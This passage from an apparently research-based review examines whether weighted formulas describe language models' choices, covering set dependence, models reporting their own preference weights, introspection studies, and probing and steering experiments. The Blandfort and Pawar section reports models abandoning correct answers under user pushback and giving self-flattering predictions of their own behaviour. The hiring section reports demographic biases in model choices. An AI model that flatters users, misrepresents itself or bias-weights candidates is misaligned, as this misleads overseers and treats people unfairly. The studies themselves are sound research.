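Both models are long out of date. Two studies from 2026 tested newer models for set dependence, though neither used the classic decoy in a choice between products or people. In the portfolio experiment by Buchanan and Foster, the third option had a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others, so adding it shouldn't favour either of them. It still changed the odds between them in all 12 models. On an index where 1 means no change, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.12 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92. A constant log-odds shift of 2.7 would give the first score, and a shift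 of 0.16 would give the second.

This comparison makes Llama look far more stable than it is. One extra percentage point of expected return adds 1.48 to Gemma's log-odds but only 0.039 to Llama's. Gemma's shift is therefore equivalent to about 1.8 percentage points of return and Llama's to about 4, so the extra option may have changed Llama's valuation more.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports on almost 300,000 calls to Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The researchers asked Jev to pick the right label for a text, such as a customer's message to a bank. They then added a third label and measured how much the log-odds between the right label and its strongest rival changed. In the two main data sets, the typical change was between 0.20 and 0.52, compared with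 0.15 to 0.17 from repeating the question. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, changed the odds.

A label similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer, which is the opposite of an attraction effect. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer lowered the right answer's probability only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas fixed scores would have lowered it to about 49%. Set dependence is sensible here, since rewording a wrong answer doesn't make the right one less likely.

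Rajput and colleagues removed the dependence almost completely by asking a separate yes/no question about each label. But the label with the highest score was then right 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's ordinary choice. So an analyst can get a fixed score for every option this way, but the scores describe a less accurate way of choosing than comparing the options directly.

### How far local weights reach

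Defenders of weighted summaries can reply that the weights are valid within a particular context. A company that always sends its booking agent the same prompt needs weights only for that prompt, and those weights may both predict the agent's choices and measure causal effects correctly. Some weights also carry over to other contexts. The effects in the hotel audit barely changed across nine wordings, and in PriceBench most format changes left the ranking of the models almost the same.

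But a good fit in one context doesn't show that the weights will be the same in another. Buchanan and Foster repeated their portfolio choices in three wordings with the same meaning. The table gives the risk weight, which measures how much return a model would give up to avoid risk. The share of variance that the formula explained is in brackets.

| Model | Original wording | Compact layout | Neutral synonyms |
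|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 (98%) | 0.0044 (95%) | 0.0050 (98%) |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0033 (94%) | 0.0039 (92%) | 0.0021 (95%) |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 (90%) | 0.0043 (94%) | 0.0043 (90%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 (89%) | 0.0002 (89%) | 0.0058 (75%) |

The formula fits Ministral well in all three wordings, but Ministral's risk weight is more than twice as large in the original wording as in the others. The risk weight is a ratio, so a change in consistency can't explain the difference. By these weights, if Ministral had to choose between a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 20% and a riskier one with 15% and 30%, it would pick the safer one about 55% of the time in the original wording and 43% in the compact layout. Gemma's risk weight barely changes, so weights fitted in one wording apply to other wordings better for some models than for others.

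Fitting new weights for every context eventually defeats the purpose of a summary. Suppose a formula has four weights and a constant, and ten yes/no features of the context might matter, such as whether the user mentions a budget. These features make 1,024 possible contexts. If each feature changes each of the five numbers by a fixed amount, regardless of the other features, the analyst needs the original five numbers and five more for each feature, or 55 in all. The analyst can estimate them from 11 contexts and then predict choices in the other 1,013. If every combination of features needs its own weights, the analyst needs 5,120 numbers and can't use the weights from one context to predict choices in another. Estimating them would take at least 61,000 choices at the 15 to 20 cases per factor that Dawes recommended.

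Set dependence raises the same problem. *DeepHalo* (2026) splits an option's value into a part that doesn't depend on its rivals, a part for each rival present, a part for each pair of rivals, and so on. On a page with eight products, that makes 128 terms for each product. If rivals affect the value only individually, eight terms are enough.

The number of contexts is therefore less important than whether the weights in some contexts predict the choices in others. Researchers can test this by holding out whole contexts instead of individual choices. With the data from Sun and colleagues, for example, they could fit the formula to four types of cue and predict choices under the fifth. The formula would probably predict correctly that a treat cue makes the premium product more popular. It would be much less reliable at predicting how the cue changes the response to a discount, since no model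 responded to all five types of cue in the predicted way.

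## Whether models can report their own weights

An analyst needs thousands of choices to fit weights for every context, but only a handful of prompts to ask a model for its weights. If the model's answers were accurate, the analyst could skip most of the experiments. But "accurate" could mean that the reported weights match those fitted to the model's choices by regression, or that they describe how the model decides.

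The chooser who demands both breakfast and free cancellation had fitted weights of 0.5 for each when half of all hotels offered each feature. A pool makes no difference to this chooser, so its weight is 0. When asked to rate how heavily each factor counts, the chooser answers 50, 50 and 0. These ratings correlate perfectly with the fitted weights, but anyone who takes them as a description of the decision will wrongly expect breakfast to help a hotel without free cancellation. The chooser couldn't state the real rule because the answer format allows only one number per factor.

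### What people know about their own weights

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Similarly, in the hotel audit by Baig and colleagues, list position affected language models' choices but hardly ever appeared in their stated reasons.

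Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's explanations with outsiders' guesses. In one experiment, students judged a job applicant from a file in which the researchers had varied details such as her looks and whether she had spilled coffee. Other students, who hadn't read the file, guessed how such details would affect people's judgments. Their guesses closely matched what the first group said had influenced them, and for most kinds of judgment neither group was right about the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with the same common-sense theories they would apply to a stranger. A correct self-report is therefore good evidence of self-knowledge only if an outsider couldn't have guessed it.

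In 1971, Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed research on stated and fitted weights in *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment*. They found that people overstate the importance of minor factors and understate how much they rely on a few major ones. A high correlation between the two sets of weights can easily hide this error. Suppose a judge's fitted weights are 60, 25, 10 and 5, and the judge reports 40, 30, 20 and 10. The correlation is 0.94, but the top factor counts 12 times as much as the bottom one in the fitted weights and only four times as much in the reported weights.

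To test self-insight, Reilly and Doherty (1989, 1992) showed people the weights fitted to their own judgments, mixed with weights fitted to other people's. Many could pick out their own. Some of the poor agreement in earlier studies may therefore come from the difficulty of putting weights into numbers. A researcher could give a language model the same recognition test.

A mismatch between stated and fitted weights can also mean that the researchers measured the wrong thing. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares the qualities people say they value in AI responses with how they rate actual responses. On average, the two hardly agreed when the researchers measured those qualities by features of the text. They agreed better when the researchers used other participants' impressions of the same qualities. For example, people who say they value clarity may reward responses that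 most readers find clear without rewarding short sentences.

### Teaching a model preferences that nobody could guess

Plunkett and colleagues designed their experiment so that common sense would not help. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Each kind of decision had five numerical factors. The researchers drew each character's five weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

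They then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 example choices per character. The examples showed which option the character would pick, but never the weights. Next, each model made 50 new choices per character, and a logistic regression estimated the weights behind them. Each model also reported how heavily it was weighting each factor. It did this in separate conversations, so it couldn't work out the weights by looking back at its choices.

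| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The random weights and the weights fitted to the trained model's choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| The trained model's reports and its fitted weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The original model's reports and the trained model's fitted weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The models had learned the preferences well and could report them moderately well. In the outsider test (last row), the original models, which hadn't seen the example choices, could hardly guess the trained models' weights, so the trained models' reports must reflect something they acquired in training. This row doesn't show how well the original models can report their own weights, because Plunkett and colleagues compared their reports with the trained models' weights.

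With correlations of 0.54 and 0.50, the reports account for about 29% and 25% of the variation in the fitted weights. The highest correlation between reported and fitted weights that Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about 0.80.

### Training a model to report better

In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained the same models to give accurate reports. For each of 50 characters, one training example paired the request for a report with the character's random weights as the correct answer. They tested the models on the other 50 characters, then swapped the two halves and averaged the results. The correlation between reports and fitted weights rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. A model that reported the random weights exactly would have scored 0.84 or 0.87, because its choices don't follow those weights perfectly.

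The third experiment tested whether the training in reporting also improves reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled. The models made choices on behalf of 100 new characters, such as picking a cereal for Jean Valjean, based on their own ideas of what each character would like. After the training, the correlation between the models' reports and the weights fitted to these choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

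Plunkett and colleagues conclude that the training improves the models' ability to explain their behaviour in general. But a model may simply have learned how to use the answer scale. It has to rate how "heavily" it weighted each factor from −100 to 100. Suppose its true weights are 80 for guest rating, 40 for room size, −20 for distance, −60 for noise and −100 for price. If it reports the correct size of every weight but leaves out the minus signs, its report correlates −0.26 with the true weights. The training examples include many negative numbers, so they could correct this mistake without teaching the model anything new about itself.

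The results for the new characters also lack a comparison with another model's predictions. The model's common sense determines the characters' preferences and could also produce its reports. To rule this out, researchers could ask GPT-4o to predict GPT-4o-mini's weights and vice versa, then check whether each model describes itself better than the other does.

### Looking inward or remembering a fact

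Even the reports about random weights don't show how the models arrive at their answers. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models introspect, that is, whether they draw on the process that produces their choices. They point out that fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may also have given the models a tendency to describe Macbeth's weights correctly without "looking inward".

Two of the researchers later called this problem causal bypassing. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025), they explain that training can change a model's preferences and, separately, its statements about them. The statements are then true, but the preferences don't cause them. Their analogy is a person who correctly says that she judges how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, but only because she has read that people generally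 do this. She may be wrong about how she judges in a new situation where she does it differently.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call the experiment "the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature". They accept that the models couldn't have guessed the weights from the prompt. But they argue that introspection also requires a model to represent its own processing as such, and that the experiment doesn't establish whether the models do this. The model may just retrieve a stored fact about its preferences. They also note that the reports concern stable preferences, while introspection in their sense would concern the computation behind a particular answer. An outsider who watched the model choose could also estimate the weights, as the experiment's researchers did.

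Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, is more optimistic. He cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a model learned to take risks only through a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to its internal activity, and could still describe itself as risk-seeking. Lindsey thinks this suggests that such self-descriptions come at least partly from an introspective mechanism. But the pattern might push the model directly towards the words "risk-seeking" as well as towards risky options, which would be another bypass. The experiment also tested a single broad tendency, which is much easier to describe than five separate weights.

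For someone who only wants to know Macbeth's weights, how the model produces its reports may not matter as long as they stay accurate. It matters when the model's preferences change later or when nobody can check the report against its choices, because a stored fact could then be out of date.

### The same experiment on open models

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the first experiment on open models, whose internal parameters researchers can inspect. They trained Qwen3 models with between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the choices of 100 characters. Models of all sizes learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between the fitted weights and the random ones, but only the largest began to report the new preferences accurately. The 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models' reports correlated negatively with their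 fitted weights, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

Accurate reports also came late in training. The table compares two saved versions of a 32-billion-parameter model.

| Correlation between | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights and fitted weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Reports and fitted weights | 0.25 | 0.83 |

A model can therefore choose in line with a set of weights long before it can state them. The 0.83 is not typical, though, because the researchers tried 15 training settings and kept the one that did best on choices and reports together. They also tried 15 settings on Google's Gemma 4 models. Some runs of the 31-billion-parameter version combined good choices with accurate reports. In all other runs with good choices, the correlation between the reports and the fitted weights was at most 0.3.

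Atkinson and colleagues then looked inside the models for what distinguished the accurate reporters from the others. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and in the accurate reporters the preferences seemed to sit in earlier layers. The researchers suspect that preferences stored in layers that come too late can still affect the choice but can't reach the parts of the model that put information into words. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, whose reports had been poor. Its reports became much more accurate. Training only later layers did not produce this improvement.

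Finally, they trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character, with one model built on the earlier version and the other on the later version. They estimated how much each part of the newly added parameters contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two sets of estimates had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts to recover the same share of the full effect.

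This is evidence against a complete bypass, since choices and reports seem to draw partly on the same stored information. It doesn't settle Singh and colleagues' objection. A model could store "Macbeth likes quiet" once during training and use this fact both to choose and to report. Its report would then have the right source but still wouldn't come from observing a decision. The two groups' similarity scores also overlap, so a low score can't show that a particular model's reports are wrong.

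### Why accurate reports don't establish a weighted sum

In all these experiments, the characters chose by weighted sums because the researchers programmed them to. The results show that some models can report a weighted sum they learned in training, but the results can't show that models' ordinary decisions are weighted sums.

The test of the choices doesn't test for interactions either. Plunkett and colleagues compared the random weights with the fitted ones, and both are lists of five numbers. If a model also developed an interaction during training, for example by giving noise more weight when a condo is large, the fitted weights could stay almost the same, because they mostly average such effects out. The correlation of at least 0.9 that Atkinson and colleagues required ensures only that the average effects are close to the intended ones, although they wrote that it "ensures that the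 models' true decision process is close to linear". To find out whether the model simply adds up the weighted factors, the researchers would have to check whether interaction terms improve predictions of new choices.

Asking the model for exactly one number per factor also assumes a weighted sum. A more revealing experiment would train some characters on rules such as "only with both breakfast and free cancellation" and let the model describe the rule in its own words. If the model could do this too, its descriptions would help find interactions, which now take thousands of choices to detect.

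### Reports about ordinary behaviour

Self-reports look weaker when nobody has instilled the preferences. In Freedman and Toni's study, the factor a model named matched the fitted driver in only 61% of cases. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, applied the outsider test to behaviour more generally. They measured how often 12 models did things such as abandoning a correct answer when the user pushed back, and asked the models to predict how these rates would vary across situations.

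| What the researchers asked | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |

The models seemed to predict their own behaviour from general information about AI systems. Frontier models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were no better than smaller models at predicting their own behaviour. Asking models about themselves rather than about AI agents in general mainly made their answers more flattering, in that they predicted less harmful behaviour.

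Blandfort and Pawar studied how often models do something, which is different from how much a factor counts in their decisions. Their results are compatible with those of Plunkett and colleagues, whose models passed the outsider test on preferences that came from recent, intensive training. But Blandfort and Pawar's results are a reason to doubt that a model's account of how it weighs factors in everyday decisions would pass the same test.

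Asking a model about itself can also change what a researcher wants to measure. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate states such as their own interest or focus from 0 to 9 during a conversation, and measured the same states from the models' internal activity. The ratings tracked the internal measure taken after the question much better than the one taken before it. A question about the length of the last response changed the internal measure just as much as a question about the state itself. Weights may be more stable than such states, but Plunkett and colleagues ask for a report instead of a decision, so the model describes a choice it never makes.

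### Changing the stated weights with LAMP

Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *LAMP*, start from the model's own explanation of an ordinary decision and test whether its answer responds to the weights it has stated. For a film review, the method works as follows:

1. The model estimates the probability that the review is positive and lists five factors behind its answer, with an importance weight for each. The researchers repeat this ten times.
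2. The model condenses the resulting 50 factors into five and gives new weights for these.
3. The researchers change the five weights slightly at random and put the changed weights into a new prompt with the same review. The model gives a new probability. They do this 50 times.
4. A linear regression predicts the probability from the changed weights.

Chen and colleagues compare this to a home-buyer with 50 clones who look at the same house with slightly different priorities. They tested four models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on film reviews, hateful comments, and prompts that only seem harmful. On average, the line explained between 16% and 42% of the variation in the probabilities.

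Chen and colleagues also tested for departures from a straight line and found no significant departure in 466 of 529 cases. This is weak support for linearity. With about 50 noisy points and such a loose fit, the test would miss many curves, and it would usually pass a model whose answer hardly changed. They describe the overall pattern as S-shaped, with the answers responding less to the weights when the probability is near 0 or 1, as we would expect if the weights acted on the log-odds scale.

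A more basic difficulty is that the prompt in step 3 tells the model to give its probability "by using the factors with respect to their importance weights". Suppose a review praises the acting (+1) and criticises the plot (−1), and the model follows the instruction literally by computing

score = w_acting × (+1) + w_plot × (−1)

Raising the weight for acting by 0.1 raises the score by 0.1, and raising the weight for plot by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1, so the regression gives slopes of +1 and −1. These slopes are the levels of the two factors in the review, not the weights the model used when it first judged the review. The fit would be perfect even if the model had originally ignored the acting and reacted only to the word "dumb" in the first line.

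LAMP therefore measures, at least in part, how closely a model follows the weights it is given. Chen and colleagues say they aim to test whether a model behaves consistently with its explanations, not whether the stated factors are causally correct. But they also call the factors "bona-fide control dials", which suggests that the factors controlled the original decision.

In their 2026 conference slides, Chen and colleagues raise a related worry that the line might hold only for artificial changes to the weights. To check, they had a language model rewrite the text to reflect different weights, so that "thoroughly uninteresting" became "somewhat engaging". The model under test, which was not given any weights, then gave a probability and a set of weights for the new text. Putting these weights into the fitted line predicted the probability better than always guessing the average.

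This removes the instruction to obey, but it also changes what the review says about the film, and a kinder review should get a higher probability whatever the weights are. The model also gives its probability and weights together, so they can fit each other even if the weights didn't cause the probability. Human evaluators mostly agreed with the direction of LAMP's slopes. For GPT-4.1-mini on film reviews, they agreed in 84% of cases. But a model that only followed the instruction would produce sensible directions too, as the acting and plot example shows.

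A simple control would be to repeat step 3 with weights the model never stated, such as equal weights or another model's. If the slopes stayed the same, researchers could learn nothing from them about the model's own weights. Researchers could also leave the weights out and change one factor in the text at a time, as in a conjoint experiment.

### Fitting weights to verbal answers with IDEA

*IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method closer to a conjoint experiment. A language model first proposes yes/no factors for a decision, such as whether a loan applicant has a good credit history. The researchers then describe combinations of these factors and ask how likely the outcome is in each case, on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". They test all 256 combinations when there are eight factors, and a random sample of 256 when there are more.

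The procedure fits a logistic formula to the answers, with a weight for each factor and an interaction for each pair. Eight factors require 37 numbers, including the constant. Phrases such as "likely" have no preset probabilities, so the procedure alternates between adjusting the formula and adjusting the probabilities assigned to the phrases until the two agree. For a real case, the language model reads the application and fills in the factors, and the formula calculates the probability.

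LAMP changes the weights, while IDEA changes the factors and records the model's answers. The model never has to state its weights, so the fitted numbers don't depend on how accurately it could do so. But they do depend on whether it responds to a short list of yes/no factors the same way it responds to a full application.

He and colleagues also tested the formula without interactions. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions with Qwen-3-32B, the largest model they used in this test.

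| Task | With interactions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Stock price movements | 69.3 | 51.7 |
| Creditworthiness | 68.9 | 60.6 |
| Common sense | 95.1 | 92.4 |
| Planning | 84.5 | 76.8 |
| Timing of events | 75.0 | 73.5 |
| Average | 78.6 | 71.0 |

The average loss of 7.6 points suggests that a plain weighted sum leaves out something useful, especially for stocks, where it does little better than chance. For two smaller models, the average losses were only 1.9 and 2.5 points. But these percentages compare the formula with the correct answers, not with the model's own decisions. When asked directly, Qwen-3-32B was right 73.2% of the time, so the full formula outperformed the model it came from, as Goldberg's formulas outperformed psychologists. We therefore can't tell from the table whether the interactions make the formula a better description of the model.

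He and colleagues also measured how well models follow instructions about weights. They told three Qwen models to ignore a factor and obtained the answers in three ways, but the factor's influence fell by only 6% to 43%. When they told the models to make one factor count a given number of times as much as another, the actual ratio missed the target by 63% to 95% on average. If the models in the LAMP study followed instructions as unreliably, that may partly explain the loose fit of its lines.

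In IDEA, by contrast, a user can remove a factor by setting its weight and its interactions to zero. He and colleagues report perfect exclusion, which follows from having the formula make the decision in place of the language model. An excluded factor could still affect the decision indirectly, because the language model reads the whole application before guessing any factor the application doesn't mention. For example, a poor credit history could lower its guess about the applicant's job security even after the user has excluded credit history.

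## Whether the weights describe internal processing and behaviour in other tasks

IDEA makes decisions with a formula, so everyone can see how it reaches them. When a language model makes the decision itself, a formula that fits its choices may only be what Hoffman called a paramorphic representation, which describes the output accurately but not the structure behind it. To support the claim that the formula also describes the model's internal process, researchers have to study what happens inside the model between the prompt and the answer.

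### What a weighted sum would look like inside a model

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. Suppose a model chooses between hotels with the weights from the first example: 1.2 for a rating point, 0.8 for a price step of $40 and 0.3 for breakfast. If it really computes this sum, its activations should meet three conditions:

- They contain a separate signal for each factor, so a researcher can tell the pattern for hotel A's rating from the pattern for its price.
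- Changing one signal moves the choice by the predicted amount. If a researcher makes the activations represent a rating of 10 while the prompt still gives 9, the log-odds of A should rise by 1.2.
- The signals combine by addition. Raising the rating signal by one point and lowering the price signal by one step should together raise the log-odds by 2.0, with or without breakfast. At some stage, the activations should also hold a partial total.

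The partial total matters because the stored table of 324 entries could pass the other tests. If a machine using the table keeps each factor in its own register and looks up an entry from the registers, overwriting the rating leads it to an entry exactly 1.2 higher. But it never computes a number for rating and price combined. A machine that adds the factors does compute that number, after which it can't distinguish an extra rating point from a $60 discount.

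Finding addition somewhere in the network isn't enough to support the process claim, which is that the model sums factors. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers, and the final log-odds are close to a sum of the layers' contributions. But this is a sum over parts of the network, and a part need not correspond to a single factor. One part might respond only to hotels with both breakfast and free cancellation, and the network would still add its output to the rest, even though that output depends on a combination of factors.

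Removing a factor from the prompt can't show how the factors combine either. The deletions by Freedman and Toni are good evidence that the fitted driver was often a cause. But deleting a factor only makes the hotels tie on it, and take-the-best agrees with a sum that has weights of 4, 2 and 1 on every possible pair, including pairs with ties. For example, if hotel A is well rated and hotel B is cheap and serves breakfast, both rules pick A, and both switch to B only if we delete the ratings.

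### Signals that a model has but may not use

Researchers look for internal signals with probes, simple formulas that try to read a factor from a model's activations. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) used probes on a choice with two conflicting factors. The prompt told Google's Gemma-2-9B to pick 1, 2 or 3 to earn that many points, and said either that picking 3 would cause it pain or that picking 2 would give it pleasure. The probes distinguished pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, even in the earliest layers. This doesn't show that the model weighs pain against points, because a single word in the prompt is enough to tell the two kinds apart. The probes also recovered much of the stated intensity of the pain or pleasure, but Bianco and Shiller fitted and scored them on the same prompts.

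A model can hold information that hardly affects its answers. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, had Mistral-7B predict how demographic groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, answer opinion surveys. A probe on one small component of the network came 21% to 31% closer to the groups' real answers than the model's own predictions did. Yet replacing the entire identity in the prompt with another changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error. Likewise, a clear internal signal for breakfast would not prove that breakfast affects the model's booking.

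*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a design that comes closer to testing the claim about internal processing. The researchers train a separate probe for each dimension of a social judgment and test it on kinds of scenario it wasn't trained on. They then alter the activations along each dimension and check whether the judgment moves in the direction that psychological theory predicts. A weighted sum also predicts how far the judgment should move.

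### Changing the signals

Bianco and Shiller steered the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, the average difference between those for pleasure prompts and those for pain prompts. Without steering, the log-odds of picking 2 over 3 were 1.25, a probability of 78%. At the layer they studied most closely, the strongest push towards pleasure raised this to 90%, and the strongest push towards pain lowered it to 42%. Small pushes had almost no effect, and the direction of the effect reversed at one of the other layers. Removing the pattern lowered the log-odds by only 0.125, so the choice hardly depended on it at that point in the network.

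The pattern doesn't behave like a factor in a weighted sum. In the pain prompts, 3 is the painful option, so a stronger pain signal should make the model avoid it, but the push towards pain made 3 more likely on average over the prompts. Bianco and Shiller also never changed the signal for points, so their experiment can't show whether the model adds points and feelings together.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, extracted an activation pattern for expertise by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences from novices. They then asked three models whether to hire applicants for an IT job while pushing the activations towards or away from expertise. The table shows how often each model's answer was yes.

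| Model | Towards expertise | No push | Away from expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

If the models added expertise to a score, equally strong pushes in opposite directions should change the log-odds by equal amounts. The two changes are 1.09 and 1.09 for Gemma-2-2B, 0 and 1.18 for Gemma-2-9B, and 1.49 and 3.37 for Llama. This check is rough because the rates are averages over many résumés and the pushes may not have been equally strong.

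Llama's results also show a limit of steering, which can make a model respond to a signal that plays little part in its ordinary decisions. Without steering, the expertise signal helped to separate the applicants that the Gemma models accepted from those they rejected, but Fuentes and Mueller found that Llama relied on other attributes.

The evidence is stronger for a signal of an option's total value. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that probes could predict the scores fitted to models' choices between outcomes, and did so better in larger models. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested whether such a signal also controls choices. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to do, fitted one score to each task and trained a probe to predict the scores. For new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated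 0.87 with the fitted scores in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

In Gemma, the researchers then added the probe's pattern to one task and subtracted it from the other. The chance that Gemma chose a task rose from about 1% with the strongest push against it to about 99% with the strongest push for it. A random pattern of the same strength had no effect. The same method did not produce a comparable change in Qwen, although the probe had predicted Qwen's preferences better.

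Gemma may thus use something like a total for each option. It could reach that total by adding up factors, but also by multiplying them or applying a rule such as "only with both breakfast and free cancellation". When both tasks were harmless, lowering the value of one could control the choice completely, but raising it had only a small effect, which counts against a simple comparison of totals. Gilg and colleagues suggest that most ordinary tasks already have a high value, which leaves little room to raise it.

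In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), researchers steered a model's internal representation of its opponent in repeated games towards a particular strategy. They then compared its play with how it plays when the opponent really uses that strategy. Steering brought the model's play closer to this target in around 70% of trials. Random changes might do so about half the time, so the representation seems to affect play, but the researchers call its influence weak.

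### Tracing hiring factors through the layers

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) combined a weighted summary with measurements inside a model. They had 29 models choose between two job candidates at a time in 177 occupations, with 70,800 choices per model. Each candidate had numerical qualifications, such as years of education, and the application stated their gender, race and any disability. For the 20 models trained further after pretraining, being female added 0.119 to a candidate's log-odds of being chosen, being Black added 0.079, and having a disability subtracted 0.066.

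The researchers found no significant interactions between these three labels, but general skills counted for more when a candidate was female, Black or disabled. A sum with one fixed weight for skills therefore leaves out part of these models' behaviour.

Wang and colleagues changed one label in a prompt and measured how far the resulting change in the activations pointed towards answer "1" rather than "2". They did this at every layer of Olmo-3-32B, before and after its later training. The training made almost no difference in the early layers. In the last layer, it raised the effect of being Black by 0.440 and of being female by 0.267, and lowered the effect of disability by 0.083.

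These measurements show roughly where in the network each label starts to influence the answer. They don't identify the signal responsible, because the researchers changed only the prompt and read the activations without altering them. The researchers could use the same method to change two labels together and check at each layer whether the effect equals the sum of the two separate effects. This would at least test whether the labels' contributions add up before the model answers.

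There is little direct evidence that the weights describe internal processing, because few studies have examined a language model's internals while it chose between options with several factors. The most direct test of whether the factors' effects add is to alter the internal signals for two factors separately and then together, and none of the studies described here did this.

### A model small enough to take apart

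In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a transformer with only two layers and 104,000 parameters on people's answers to the Moral Machine's dilemmas. It correctly predicted 77% of the answers to new dilemmas. Instead of text, its input is how many of each of 23 kinds of character, such as doctors or criminals, are on each side of the dilemma.

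The researchers used the network's choices between pairs of characters to derive a moral weight for each kind of character, with a man counting as 1. They multiplied each weight by the number of characters of that kind and added up each side. The network chose the side with the higher total in 92.1% of 350,000 dilemmas. Always predicting the more common answer would have been right 77.7% of the time.

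The researchers then examined 256 neurons, or individual computing units, in the second layer and found 45 that carry the result of this comparison. From the activity of these 45, they could tell which side had the higher total in about 95% of cases. But when they switched the 45 off, the network still agreed with the weighted sum in 90.8% of dilemmas. Switching off the same number of random neurons made almost no difference, so the 45 do contribute, but most of the computation must happen elsewhere or have a backup.

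This experiment shows that a transformer can learn to make choices that mostly follow a weighted sum, and that a signal for the result can be easy to read even when the network barely depends on it. It can't establish whether large language models work the same way. Goel and colleagues gave their network the factors as separate inputs, while a language model has to extract them from prose, and Gemma-2-9B has more than 80,000 times as many parameters as their network. The 45 neurons carry the result of the comparison, so they don't show that the network multiplied each number by a weight and added the products.

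### Reasoning written before the choice

Many current models reason in text before they answer. A model could write out a weighted sum, scoring each hotel on rating, price and breakfast, multiplying the scores by stated weights and naming the hotel with the higher total. Anyone could then read the weights for that choice, but the answer might not depend on the written calculation, and something the text doesn't mention might influence the numbers.

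Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, developed a way to measure whether a written reason affects a decision. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview applicants for a mid-level IT job, using eight résumé prompts to which its answers varied. They generated 500 reasoning texts for each version of a résumé, cut them off at every sentence and had the model write a new continuation from each cut. They then grouped similar sentences and calculated

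effect = P(yes | text including the sentence) − P(yes | text before the sentence)

Suppose the model recommends an interview in 46% of continuations that start just before the sentence "His skills are relevant" and in 48% of those that start just after it. The sentence's effect is then 2 percentage points. Comparing effects is more informative than checking which sentences appear with which answers. For example, "Therefore, the answer is no" nearly always comes before a no, but it has almost no effect because the earlier text has already determined the answer.

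Some of the most influential sentences didn't mention a factor. "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of a yes by 1.9 to 7.5 points on seven of the résumés. The researchers think it serves as a reminder that an interview is a lower bar than a job offer. In a weighted sum, such a reminder would change the constant. One sentence that did mention a factor, "He's bilingual in English and Spanish", lowered the chance by 5.9 points on one résumé.

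A reason's content doesn't always show whether it pushes the model towards a yes or a no. Macar and colleagues report that remarks about an applicant being too senior or overqualified were among the strongest pushes towards a no. But the sentence "So maybe he's overqualified" raised the chance of a yes by 1.0 to 1.3 points on four résumés, perhaps because the model would otherwise have written a firmer objection. An analyst therefore can't assign one fixed weight to "overqualified" wherever it appears.

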